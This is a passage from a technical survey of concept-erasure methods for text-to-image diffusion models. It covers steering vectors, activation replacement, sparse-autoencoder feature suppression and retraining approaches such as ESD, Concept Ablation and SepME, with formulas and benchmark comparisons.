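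RASteer also erases Snoopy better, which is more surprising because it removes part of his steering vector. The likely reason is the scaling. Once the shared part shrinks, more of the vector's length points towards what is specific to Snoopy. In the two-dimensional example, if a target activation is $(2, 6)$, with little of the shared feature, plain steering leaves 2.9 of its vertical component and the adaptive rule leaves 1.5.

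RASteer improves on CASteer less for artistic styles. Van Gogh's style remained about as recognisable with RASteer as with CASteer, and RASteer's images had a higher CLIP score with their prompts (23.4 compared with 20.4), which may mean that more of his style survived. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, CLIP recognised Van Gogh in 39.6 percent of RASteer's images and 35.0 percent of CASteer's. On version 2.1, RASteer erased his style much better, lowering recognition to 18.3 percent compared with CASteer's 34.2 percent, but recognition of Hokusai fell from 96.7 to 91.7 percent. RASteer's results were more consistent for Snoopy, where it at least halved CASteer's recognition rate on all three versions.

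RASteer needs a list of concepts to protect, which makes its preservation results look better than they would be in ordinary use. When Wu and colleagues erased Snoopy, the list consisted of the other characters in the test, so the preservation results cover only concepts that RASteer has vectors for. RASteer protects an unlisted character, such as Garfield, only to the extent that its contrast resembles those of the listed characters. Results on ordinary COCO captions give some idea of the benefit for unlisted concepts. After nudity erasure, the COCO pictures had an FID of 17.8 with CASteer and 17.5 with RASteer, again measured against the unsteered model's pictures. LPIPS, which measures change between pairs of pictures, was 0.351 with CASteer and 0.304 with RASteer.

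Adding every conceivable concept to the list wouldn't solve this problem. The smallest cross-attention outputs in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 320 entries. If 320 retained concepts had linearly independent steering vectors, those vectors would span the whole space. The overlap would then be 1, $\lambda$ would be 0, and RASteer would be the same as CASteer. Even with far fewer concepts, the overlap would grow as the list did, regardless of meaning, because even an unrelated direction lies partly inside a large subspace.

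### How hard to steer

Stronger steering removes more of the target concept but also affects other concepts more. When Wu and colleagues raised the steering strength $\beta$ from 1.5 to 4, recognition of erased characters fell from 29.5 to 7.9 percent, while recognition of retained characters fell only from 99.3 to 98.1 percent. For styles, recognition of the target fell from 38.2 to 1.7 percent, and recognition of retained artists fell from 99.0 to 93.3 percent. A model owner who cares mainly about removing a style might reasonably choose a value above the default of 2.

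Recognition rates make strong steering look safer than it is, however. When Gaintseva and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.4 away from nudity, they measured FID on ordinary captions at several strengths:

| $\beta$ | FID with gate | FID without gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| 2 | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 28.7 |
| 4 | 36.5 | 51.1 |

Image quality deteriorates quickly above $\beta = 2$, and here the gate does help. On SDXL and SANA, a diffusion transformer with separate cross-attention layers, however, FID barely changed up to $\beta = 4$, so the right strength has to be found for each model. Ungated steering on SANA let through more nudity at $\beta = 4$ than at $\beta = 2$, whereas gated steering did not. This fits the concern that reversing a negative component adds the target.

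### Steering Flux

Flux has no separate cross-attention output to steer, so *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers its text vectors instead. Each transformer block in Flux adds an update to the vectors it receives, so correcting only the update would leave the target concept in the incoming vectors. SHIFT therefore subtracts its steering vectors from the sum. One set of steering vectors, computed at the first denoising step, works about as well as a separate set for every step.

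SHIFT's gate depends on the prompt rather than on each image position. It multiplies the steering strength by the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and the target's, with negative values set to zero, so an unrelated prompt should receive little steering. But a prompt that only implies the target may also have a low similarity and therefore receive too little steering.

The gate's benefit for a single target is again modest. On nudity, it slightly raised the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match ordinary captions, from 31.18 to 31.50, but left 105 detections instead of 85. When Konovalova and colleagues erased Snoopy, pictures of dogs had an FID of 64.9 with the gate and 41.1 without it (lower is better), although the ungated version removed almost as much of Snoopy. The two versions used different strengths, so the gate may not have caused the difference, but it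 didn't visibly protect neighbouring concepts. Konovalova and colleagues consider the gate optional for a single target but recommend it for several, because each target then has its own gate and a prompt about one doesn't trigger the vectors for all the others.

Small details were difficult to remove. At the highest strength tested, the share of pictures with glasses fell from 93.2 to 52.2 percent, and the pictures as a whole changed considerably.

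SHIFT forms its pairs by adding the target to a neutral prompt. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026), which presents another method for transformers like Flux, swaps the target for a safe alternative. For example, it pairs "a photo of Taylor Swift" with "a photo of a Caucasian woman", so most of what women have in common should cancel.

### Replacing activations instead of subtracting from them

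A method can also overwrite the activations that carry the target. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this in the feed-forward layers, using values recorded from another prompt. GPT-4 writes ten captions that contain the target, then rewrites each one without it. The rewritten caption, which ActErase calls the source prompt, serves as the base prompt. The two captions in a pair match less closely than those made from templates. The instructions ask GPT-4 for a "very positive" sentence and allow it to contradict the original, so the setting or action may change along with the target.

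ActErase runs the model on both prompts and gives each activation an importance score based on Wanda, the score that ConceptPrune also uses. Let $I_s$ be the score on the source prompt and $I_t$ the score on the target prompt. The mask selects the activations that satisfy both conditions in

$$M = (I_s \ge \tau) \wedge (I_s < I_t)$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. During generation, ActErase computes

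$$x' = M \odot \bar{x}_s + (1 - M) \odot x$$

Here $x$ is the current activations, $\bar{x}_s$ is the source activations averaged over the denoising steps, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The edit replaces the current activations inside the mask with the stored source values and leaves the rest unchanged.

The first condition excludes activations that are silent on the source prompt and strong on the target prompt, because their $I_s$ is low. This is odd, since such activations are the clearest sign of the target. Requiring a high $I_t$ instead, as ConceptPrune's rule does, would include them. The researchers also report that a larger $\tau$ replaces more activations, which is the opposite of what the formula implies, so their code probably treats $\tau = 0.01$ as the top 1 percent.

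Replacing activations with the source average has an advantage over setting them to zero, because the average is a value from normal operation. Zero may be unusual for a given hidden unit, and later layers may respond badly to it. But ActErase has no gate, so it inserts the same stored values when generating every picture, including pictures of retained concepts. Its precision therefore depends entirely on the mask. Replacing all the activations removed all nudity but raised FID on ordinary captions from 17.0 to 84.6. With the mask at $\tau = 0.01$, FID was 16.7.

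### ActErase's results

For styles, a classifier named the likeliest artists for pictures from 50 prompts per artist. This table gives the share of pictures for which the correct artist was among the top five:

| Erased artist | Unedited model | ConceptPrune | ActErase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 96% | 18% | 10% |
| Picasso | 100% | 48% | 30% |
| Leonardo da Vinci | 26% | 2% | 2% |

ActErase erases the styles of Van Gogh and Picasso more thoroughly than ConceptPrune does. The result for Leonardo means little because the classifier rarely recognised his style even before erasure. The comparison measures preservation only on ordinary captions, so it doesn't show whether the model can still produce Monet's style after Van Gogh's is removed.

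For objects, Sun, Zhong and colleagues report accuracy after the edit as a percentage of accuracy before it. Their main comparison targets four Imagenette classes: church, tench, French horn and garbage truck. ActErase and ConceptPrune both almost eliminated the targets, but on average ActErase kept 82 percent of the accuracy on the other nine classes, while ConceptPrune kept 68 percent. TRCE, a retraining method, kept 95 percent and eliminated three of the four targets, but it left 72 percent of the accuracy on churches.

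The appendix lists ActErase's results for all ten classes, and they are less favourable. The main comparison includes only the four classes with the best preservation. When ActErase erased one of the other six, the retained classes kept only 61 percent of their accuracy on average. Preservation was worst when it erased the cassette player, at 39 percent. Chain saws kept 22 percent of their accuracy after being erased. Across all ten classes, the targets kept about 4 percent on average and the retained classes about 70 percent.

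ActErase can also erase several targets at once by combining their masks and averaging the stored values where the masks overlap. When the researchers erased four kinds of unsafe content together, the model generated almost no people, which they attribute to the larger number of replaced activations. The captions for violence, self-harm and sexual content also nearly all involve people, so every mask probably includes some of the activations used to generate people.

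CASteer works best in cross-attention layers, while ActErase works best in feed-forward layers. ActErase left 206 nudity detections when it replaced cross-attention activations and 6 when it replaced feed-forward activations. Gaintseva and colleagues found that steering with CASteer outside cross-attention badly distorted the images. The best layers probably differ because subtraction requires the target to lie along one direction, whereas replacement requires it to be concentrated in particular activations.

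### Reversibility and running cost

An operator can turn steering off by skipping the subtraction, and can apply it to only some requests without storing a second model. Deleted weights can also be restored if the owner keeps a copy. For FIA's edit of ten objects, that copy is about 206,000 numbers, fewer than the roughly 620,000 in CASteer's 800 vectors for a single target. In practice, though, choosing a different set of vectors for each request is easier than changing the weights.

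That convenience is a weakness when other people have the model, because the target concept is still in the weights and anyone running the model on their own computer can leave out the steering. Konovalova and colleagues therefore recommend SHIFT for hosted services, where users never receive the weights, and describe it as a complement to editing the weights.

Unlike weight deletion, steering adds some computation to every image. It requires an inner product and a subtraction at every image position in each steered layer, which is far less arithmetic than the layer already performs. ActErase took 800 seconds to generate 1,000 images, while two retrained models in the same test took 700 and 800 seconds. Preparation took about five minutes for ActErase. CASteer took seven minutes to compute the Snoopy vectors for SDXL, using a faster version of the model that generates an image in one step.

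CASteer can avoid even the small running cost if it gives up the gate. Without the maximum, the correction is a fixed matrix:

$$c' = (I - \beta f f^\top)\,c$$

If the same $f$ is used at every denoising step, as in Gaintseva and colleagues' experiments with SDXL, the owner can permanently multiply this matrix into the last weight matrix of the cross-attention layer. This loses very little on SDXL, because the gated and ungated versions gave nearly identical results for Snoopy and neighbouring concepts.

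$\beta$ determines whether anyone can undo the edit. At $\beta = 1$, the matrix destroys the component along $f$, and no later multiplication can restore it. At $\beta = 2$, the matrix reverses that component, so multiplying by it again recovers the original weights, apart from rounding errors. Someone who received the edited model could probably estimate $f$ by running similar prompt pairs on it. For a permanent edit to weights that will be released, $\beta = 1$ is therefore the better choice, although it removes less of the target from the pictures.

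## Contrasting learned features instead of raw activations

The steering vector for Snoopy also produced a boy because a single direction combines everything that tends to change when Snoopy appears. Some methods therefore convert the activations into a long list of features before comparing them. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as fur or a brush stroke, and most features are zero at any given image position. If Snoopy and the boy have separate features, a method can suppress Snoopy's and leave the boy's unchanged.

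### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns these features from a large sample of activations. (It has nothing to do with the autoencoder that compresses images into latents.) Given the activation vector $x$ at one image position, it computes

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero, which gives the feature list $z$. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ then rebuilds the activation from the few features that remain, and $b$ is a learned offset. Training minimises

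$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, can make features useful again after they have stopped responding.

Each feature $i$ has its own column $d_i$ in the decoder matrix, and the rebuilt activation is $b + \sum_i z_i d_i$. Changing $z_i$ alone therefore moves the rebuilt activation only along $d_i$.

Because the network can use only a few features at a time, it does best by learning patterns that recur often. But the loss doesn't require a pattern to belong to a single concept. A single hoof feature shared by horses, donkeys and cows may reconstruct activations more efficiently than a separate feature for each animal.

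### Scoring and suppressing features in SAeUron

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained two sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.5, one for erasing objects and one for erasing styles. Each takes as input the output of one cross-attention block in the U-Net. To choose the blocks, they disabled each one in turn and selected those whose removal most damaged objects or styles.

The training activations came from prompts for UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that covers 20 kinds of object and 50 styles and supplies a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to draw them. Cywiński and Deja used 80 prompts per object, added the styles to those prompts, and collected activations at all 50 denoising steps. Their autoencoders expand each activation vector from 1,280 numbers to 20,480 features, of which about 32 are active at a time. The training used no concept labels.

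Labels come in afterwards, when the method looks for the target's features. Let $\mu_i^{c}$ be the average value of feature $i$ on prompts with the target, and $\mu_i^{\neg c}$ its average on prompts with other concepts. At each denoising step, the feature's score is

$$s_i = \frac{\mu_i^{c}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{c}} - \frac{\mu_i^{\neg c}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\neg c}}$$

A feature's score is its share of all feature activity on the target prompts minus its share on the other prompts. The method discards features that activate almost never or unusually often, then selects the highest-scoring of the rest.

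During generation, SAeUron changes a selected feature only where its value $z_i$ exceeds its average over all the sample prompts. It replaces $z_i$ with

$$z_i' = \gamma\,\mu_i^{c}\,z_i$$

where $\gamma$ is a negative number. If $\gamma = -1$ and $\mu_i^c = 2$, a value of 3 becomes −6, so the edit pushes the activation away from the feature as well as removing it. The method then decodes the altered list and adds back the original reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, so that detail the autoencoder missed still reaches the next layer.

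### Every other concept as the base

SAeUron's score contrasts the target concept with a collection of other concepts. For styles, this works much like using matched prompts, because Cywiński and Deja use the same 20 scenes for every style. The score compares a cat in Van Gogh's style with the same cat in 49 other styles, so the cat and most of what stylised pictures have in common should cancel out. Using "a cat" as the base would cancel out only the cat.

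Prompts for objects are less well matched. Dog prompts and sandwich prompts describe different scenes, so a dog's usual surroundings can remain in the contrast. A more serious problem is that averaging over many other concepts hardly cancels a feature that the target shares with only one of them.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose an autoencoder has three features with perpendicular directions of length one. The first responds only to horses, the second to hooves and the third to grass:

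| Picture | Horse only | Hooves | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse in a field | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Donkey in a field | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Empty field | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The raw difference between the horse and the empty field is $(4, 4, 0)$. Steering along this direction with strength $\beta = 1$ turns the horse into $(0, 0, 2)$, an empty field, but it also turns the donkey into $(-2, 2, 2)$, which halves its hoof component and makes its horse component negative.

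With SAeUron's score, the result depends on the base. Suppose that there are 19 other concepts, and that all of them except the donkey produce the same activations as the empty field:

| Base | Score, horse only | Score, hooves | Score, grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| All 19 other concepts | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.70 |
| Donkey | 0.40 | −0.27 | −0.13 |

The hooves feature still scores 0.30 against all the other concepts, because only one concept in 19 shares it. A method that selects the two highest-scoring features would suppress hooves and erase the donkey too. With the donkey as the base, only the horse feature has a positive score. Setting that feature to zero leaves the donkey unchanged and turns the horse's pattern into $(0, 4, 2)$, the same as the donkey's, so the model would presumably draw a donkey instead of a horse.

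A raw contrast with the donkey as its base would be $(4, 0, 0)$ and would work equally well here. But features make a poor base easier to correct, because the owner can see that hooves are on the list, check which pictures activate that feature, and decide to leave it alone.

### What SAeUron achieves

UnlearnCanvas uses trained classifiers to check whether the target style or object is gone, whether other concepts of the same kind remain, and whether concepts of the other kind remain. SalUn, included for comparison, retrains only the weights most relevant to the target.

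| Target | Method | Target removed | Same kind kept | Other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | SAeUron | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Style | SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| Style | Gandikota and colleagues' method | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| Object | SAeUron | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Object | SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Object | Gandikota and colleagues' method | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |

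SAeUron has the best balance for styles. For objects, SalUn does better on all three measures, and SAeUron leaves the target recognisable in about a fifth of the pictures. Cywiński and Deja took the other methods' results from the benchmark.

Erasing each style took one feature, while the number for objects ranged from one for cats to 30 for trees, with 25 for horses. The features chosen for dogs often responded to parts such as ears and paws, which many other animals also have, and Cywiński and Deja acknowledge that SAeUron has trouble preserving concepts similar to the target.

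They also trained an autoencoder for nudity, using activations from 30,000 COCO captions and the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman". Nudity detections on I2P fell from 743 to 18, while the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 31.34 to 30.89. The autoencoder slowed generation by about 2 percent.

SAeUron can also suppress many styles together. When Cywiński and Deja erased 49 of the 50 styles, the classifier still recognised the remaining one in 96.7 percent of pictures. In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, however, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) used SAeUron to erase five objects one after another, and average accuracy on what the model should keep fell from 97.9 percent after the first to 5.0 percent after the fifth.

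### Training the features to separate concepts

Kim, Jung and colleagues blame this damage on shared features. Their method, SAEParate, adds a term to the autoencoder's training loss that encourages different concepts to use different features.

For each training picture, SAEParate averages the features over all image positions, giving more weight to positions that attend to the concept's name. It takes the features before TopK and scales the average to length one, which gives a vector $u_i$. The extra loss is

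$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j \in P(i)} \log\frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(u_i \cdot u_k/\tau)}$$

where $N$ is the number of samples in the batch and $P(i)$ contains the other samples with the same concept label as sample $i$. The loss is low when samples of one concept have similar features and samples of different concepts don't. The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.07, makes small differences in similarity count heavily.

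Suppose a horse sample has a similarity of 0.9 with another horse and 0.8 with a donkey, and there are no other samples. Its loss is about 0.21. If training lowers the similarity with the donkey to 0.1, the loss is almost zero.

SAEParate adds this loss, multiplied by a small constant, to the usual autoencoder loss. It also gives the encoder an extra nonlinear layer, because a single matrix may not be flexible enough to separate concepts whose activations overlap. Scoring and suppression work as in SAeUron.

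Kim, Jung and colleagues counted how many selected features each pair of objects shared. SAeUron's feature lists overlapped substantially. With SAEParate, the overlap fell to zero for the subset of objects in their main comparison, and they report a considerable reduction across all 20 objects. Part of the reduction may reflect shorter lists, since SAEParate selects only one to four features per object (three for horses).

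Separate features don't prove that the diffusion model itself represents the concepts separately. A feature that responds only to horses can still have a decoder direction that includes hooves. But it would be a much better gate than the inner product with the steering vector, because a picture of a donkey wouldn't activate it, so the edit wouldn't change the donkey.

The separation makes the autoencoder's reconstruction somewhat worse. In a test with equal training steps, the share of activation variance it failed to reproduce rose from 17.2 to 21.7 percent. However, the CLIP score of the generated pictures didn't fall.

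Since SAEParate trains for longer than the original SAeUron, Kim, Jung and colleagues also retrained SAeUron for the same number of passes through the data:

| Target | Method | Passes | Target removed | Same kind kept | Other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | SAeUron | 5 | 77.4% | 95.7% | 95.2% |
| Object | SAeUron | 40 | 76.0% | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| Object | SAEParate | 40 | 95.2% | 95.9% | 94.3% |
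| Style | SAeUron | 20 | 96.9% | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Style | SAEParate | 20 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.3% |

Longer training didn't help SAeUron, so training length doesn't explain the large improvement on objects. An experiment on one-eighth of the training prompts tested the two new parts separately. The contrastive loss alone raised object removal from 58.1 to 83.8 percent, the extra layer alone lowered it to 47.6 percent, and together they reached 95.6 percent. The extra layer evidently helps only when it is trained to separate concepts.

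SAEParate was also much better at erasing one combination of object and style, such as dogs in a cartoon style, while keeping other dogs and other cartoons. It averaged 94.5 percent over four measures, compared with 56.9 percent for SAeUron. But SAEParate's training for this task used labels for the combinations it would later erase, an advantage SAeUron didn't have.

The main drawback of this approach is that it needs labels, although they can be coarse. To erase golden retrievers, Kim, Jung and colleagues labelled pictures only as "forget" or "retain", with 13 other breeds in the "retain" group. SAEParate removed the target completely and kept 77.2 percent accuracy on the other breeds.

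*SAEmnesia* (2025) uses labels more strictly by assigning each concept to a single feature during training. This makes the concept's feature easy to find and cuts the search for good settings by about 97 percent. In Kim, Jung and colleagues' comparison, *SAEmnesia* removed objects almost as well as SAEParate but preserved other content less well.

### Turning features into a weight edit

SAeUron and SAEParate run an autoencoder during generation, so anyone with a copy of the model can remove the autoencoder, just as they can leave out a steering vector. *Concept Acupuncturist* instead uses an autoencoder to work out what a block should compute, then retrains the block to compute it.

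The main experiments use SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Four public autoencoders exist for different blocks of this model, so the method requires no autoencoder training. ChatGPT supplies 50 prompts per concept. Each prompt for nudity and Van Gogh's style has a counterpart without the target, but the comparison prompts for churches and parachutes describe other objects and aren't matched to the target prompts.

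The method scores features with essentially the same formula as SAeUron. It selects the block that contains the highest-scoring feature, then keeps every feature in that block that scores at least 20 percent as high. This gave two features each for nudity and Van Gogh, eight for churches and nine for parachutes. Suppressing a single feature removed nudity in the example pictures, but suppressing any one of the five most active church features did not remove a church.

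The next step multiplies the best feature by a negative number $a$, such as −8 for nudity. The other selected features get a smaller multiplier in proportion to their scores, so a feature with half the top score gets −4. Decoding the altered features gives a corrected output $y$ for the block. Retraining then adjusts only that block's weights to minimise

$$L = \underbrace{\text{mean}\,\|f(x) - y\|^2}_{\text{target prompts}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\text{mean}\,\|f(x) - f_0(x)\|^2}_{\text{other prompts}}$$

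Here $x$ is the block's input, $f$ is the block being retrained and $f_0$ is the original block. The first term trains the block to apply the correction, and the second keeps its behaviour on other prompts close to the original. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Because the method records the inputs and outputs in advance, it doesn't need to generate images during retraining. The whole edit can take less than three minutes, and the edited model runs at its original speed. SAeUron slowed SDXL-Turbo by 73 percent in the same study.

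### Results on four targets

A classifier checked how often the target was absent from pictures made in four denoising steps. FID, averaged over the four edits, compares the edited and original models' pictures for prompts without the target.

| Method | Nudity absent | Van Gogh absent | Church absent | Parachute absent | Average FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 11.6% | 7.7% | 0.8% | 2.0% | – |
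| *Concept Acupuncturist* | 97.6% | 62.5% | 70.4% | 46.0% | 30.5 |
| SAeUron | 24.8% | 29.0% | 20.0% | 17.6% | 27.8 |
| ConceptPrune | 71.2% | 66.1% | 21.6% | 21.2% | 37.4 |
| UCE | 30.6% | 52.6% | 7.2% | 36.4% | 25.0 |
| Gandikota and colleagues' method | 25.1% | 1.1% | 3.6% | 82.8% | 37.5 |

*Concept Acupuncturist* is clearly the best at removing nudity and churches. Parachutes were harder to remove, and pieces of fabric often remained. Gandikota and colleagues' method scored higher on parachutes, but its pictures were abstract and cartoonish, so the classifier may have missed distorted parachutes.

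With one denoising step, *Concept Acupuncturist* removed Van Gogh's style from 95.9 percent of pictures. This figure overstates the method's effect, because the classifier did not detect the style in 57.7 percent of the unedited model's one-step pictures.

The nudity edit sometimes removed the whole person. The correction suppresses features without specifying what should replace them, so it doesn't steer the model toward drawing clothes. Lower suppression strengths reduced the problem.

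On Stable Diffusion 1.4, *Concept Acupuncturist* removed the four targets from 95.4 percent of pictures on average, and SAeUron from 97.4 percent. But SAeUron's average FID was 267, compared with 82 for *Concept Acupuncturist*. A value that high suggests ruined pictures, although Cywiński and Deja measured good image quality after erasing nudity from the same model. SAeUron's suppression was probably too strong in the later test.

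### Measuring precision inside the model

The same study proposes two scores for how precisely an edit changes the model's features. The Feature Overlap (FO) score lists the 20 most active features before and after the edit. Let $r_c$ be the fraction of the list that stays the same on target prompts, and $r_{\neg c}$ the fraction that stays the same on other prompts. Then

$$\text{FO} = \frac{(1 - r_c) + r_{\neg c}}{2}$$

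If two of the 20 features survive on target prompts and 18 survive on the others, FO is $(0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9$. The Feature Activation Correlation (FAC) score uses the same formula but replaces the two fractions with cosine similarities between the average feature activations before and after the edit, so it also reflects changes in activation strength.

| Method | Average FO | Average FAC |
|---|---|---|
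| *Concept Acupuncturist* | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Gandikota and colleagues' method | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| ConceptPrune | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| UCE | 0.57 | 0.53 |

An unchanged model scores 0.5 on both measures because its features stay the same for every prompt, but a model whose features have all changed also scores 0.5. *Concept Acupuncturist* interprets UCE's low scores as a sign that UCE changed little, but the scores alone can't rule out widespread damage. Reporting the target and non-target parts separately would avoid this ambiguity.

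The comparison also favours *Concept Acupuncturist*, as the paper acknowledges, because its retraining aims to change the same kind of features that the scores measure. A high score doesn't guarantee good pictures either. Gandikota and colleagues' method scored 0.93 and 0.97 on parachutes, though its pictures for that target were very distorted.

### What the features miss and what they cost

An autoencoder can help only if it has learned features for the target. Castle, for example, isn't among the 20 objects used to train SAeUron's object autoencoder. But the list includes "architectures" and "towers", so some features probably respond to castles, though suppressing them could also damage images of other buildings.

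Cywiński and Deja measured this problem for styles by training an autoencoder on only 25 of the 50. SAeUron then removed the styles in its training data from 99.8 percent of pictures, but unseen styles from only 51.0 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for SAEParate in the same test. An autoencoder trained on more varied pictures should cover more targets, though the church and parachute results show that it may still spread an object over many features.

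Reconstruction also loses information. SAeUron's two autoencoders fail to reproduce 18 and 20 percent of the variance in the activations. Adding the reconstruction error back preserves this detail, but it also preserves any part of the target that the features don't capture. The formula in *Concept Acupuncturist* doesn't add the error back, so retraining may cause the block to lose some detail on target prompts along with the target itself.

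Training an autoencoder also takes far longer than computing a plain contrast. SAeUron's object and style autoencoders took almost 28 and 59 hours, respectively, on one graphics card. SAEParate's took 46 and 20 hours, respectively, on a much more powerful card. FIA's masks take seconds and CASteer's vectors take minutes. One autoencoder can serve many targets, so the training time is easier to justify for a long list of styles than for a single object.

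## Retraining or rewriting weights against the contrast

An unlearning method can also train the diffusion model directly against the prompt contrast. Two research groups published such methods in March 2023, and papers introducing new methods still use both as standard comparisons.

### Erased Stable Diffusion reverses the contrast

Gandikota and colleagues call their retraining method Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It starts from the bracketed term in classifier-free guidance, the difference between the noise estimates with and without the prompt, and trains the model to do the opposite of what that difference calls for. Let $\epsilon^*$ be the frozen original model and $\epsilon$ the copy in training. The loss is

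$$L = \big\|\,\epsilon(x_t, c) - \big(\epsilon^*(x_t) - \eta\,[\,\epsilon^*(x_t, c) - \epsilon^*(x_t)\,]\big)\big\|^2$$

where $c$ is the target's name and $\eta$ sets the strength. The edited model generates the partly denoised images $x_t$ itself, so ESD needs no data beyond the name. Training takes 1,000 steps.

Suppose one entry of the noise estimate is 2 without the prompt and 5 with it, a contrast of 3. At $\eta = 1$, the copy learns to predict $2 - 3 = -1$ when given the prompt. If its unprompted estimate is still 2, the new contrast is −3, and ordinary guidance pushes the picture away from Van Gogh as strongly as it previously pushed towards him.

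Nothing in this loss mentions retained concepts, so their protection depends on which weights the training may change. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers. It mainly changes the response to the target's name, which suits artists' styles. ESD-u trains the other layers and can remove nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it, but it does more collateral damage. The strength matters too, as Gandikota and colleagues found when they erased nudity with ESD-u and then tested the model on Imagenette objects:

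| $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from the weakest setting to the strongest removes a little more nudity and does almost five times as much damage.

A reversed contrast also doesn't specify what the model should draw instead. *All but One* (2023) criticises ESD for turning target concepts into unrelated things and for changing the layout of other images.

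### Concept Ablation closes the contrast

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, make the replacement explicit. Their method, Concept Ablation, trains the model to respond to a target prompt $c^*$, such as "a cute little Grumpy Cat", as it responds to an anchor prompt $c$, "a cute little cat". Leaving out a factor that weights the denoising steps, the loss is

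$$L = \big\|\,\text{sg}[\epsilon(x_t, c)] - \epsilon(x_t, c^*)\,\big\| + \lambda\,\big\|\,\epsilon_{\text{true}} - \epsilon(x_t, c)\,\big\|$$

Here $x_t$ is a picture of an ordinary cat with the noise $\epsilon_{\text{true}}$ added. The symbol sg ("stop gradient") holds the anchor response in the first term fixed, so that term adjusts only the response to Grumpy Cat. The second term is the ordinary training loss on cat pictures. It keeps the response to "cat" from drifting, which is a risk because "Grumpy Cat" contains that word.

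To get training data, Kumari and colleagues ask ChatGPT for 200 prompts about cats, generate 1,000 pictures from them, and then change "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. Each original prompt and its edited version differ only in the target concept, and training shrinks the contrast between them towards zero instead of reversing it.

They also tried training the model to do badly on pictures of the target. With longer training, the pictures it generated turned into noise, and related concepts degraded more than with Concept Ablation.

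The anchor is the only retained concept in the loss, which has no term for related concepts such as Siamese and Persian cats. Kumari and colleagues sometimes saw slight damage to related concepts, such as Monet's style after they erased Van Gogh's. The loss also covers only prompts that name the target. After the edit, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced Van Gogh's picture until they erased that phrase as well.

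### SepME makes the old and new contrasts uncorrelated

Reversing the contrast may change the model more than necessary. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Separable Multi-Concept Erasure from Diffusion Models*, present SepME, which stops earlier. Like ESD, it represents a concept by the difference $\Delta$ between the noise estimates for its prompt and for an empty one. SepME computes this difference in the original model and in the edited one, multiplies the two entry by entry, and averages the products:

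$$L_{\text{cor}} = \text{mean}(\Delta_{\text{old}} \odot \Delta_{\text{new}})$$

The two differences start out identical, so the loss is positive. Training lowers the loss to zero and then stops. If training continued, the product would become negative and the contrast would start to reverse, as in ESD. A penalty on the size of the weight change further protects other concepts.

A product of zero doesn't fully determine $\Delta_{\text{new}}$. If $\Delta_{\text{old}} = (3, 1)$, then $\Delta_{\text{new}} = (0, 0)$ and $\Delta_{\text{new}} = (1, -3)$ both give a product of zero. With $(0, 0)$ the prompt no longer has any effect, while with $(1, -3)$ it has as much effect as before but in a new direction. The products also vary a lot from one noisy image to the next, so SepME stops when their running average reaches zero, even though some images may still have a clearly positive product.

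Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures in the styles of nine artists and used it to test this loss:

| Erased style | Style in the prompt | ESD | Concept Ablation | SepME's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | Van Gogh | 32.0% | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Van Gogh | Picasso | 100.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Van Gogh | Cézanne | 100.0% | 82.0% | 100.0% |
| Picasso | Picasso | 40.0% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
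| Picasso | Van Gogh | 90.8% | 68.4% | 90.8% |
| Picasso | Cézanne | 100.0% | 75.2% | 100.0% |

SepME's loss erases more than ESD and spares the other painters equally well. Concept Ablation erases both targets completely but does more damage.

The full method also lets an owner restore a concept, for example after licensing one artist's work. Each target gets its own weight change, which the owner can include or leave out. SepME keeps these changes from interfering with one another by restricting each one to directions that have no effect on the text embeddings of the other targets or of the empty prompt.

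SepME's exact protection covers only the other target concepts, which the owner also wants to erase. To preserve everything else, SepME relies on keeping the changes small. Adding retained concepts to the restriction would help, but Stable Diffusion represents each prompt with 77 vectors of 768 numbers, so about ten prompts could use up nearly all the available directions.

### CoreUnlearn changes one component

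The contrast with an empty prompt contains much more than the part that makes a horse recognisable. In June 2026, three of SepME's researchers proposed a way to find that part. Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026), in *CoreUnlearn*, train a small network to split the contrast into four components that add up to the original:

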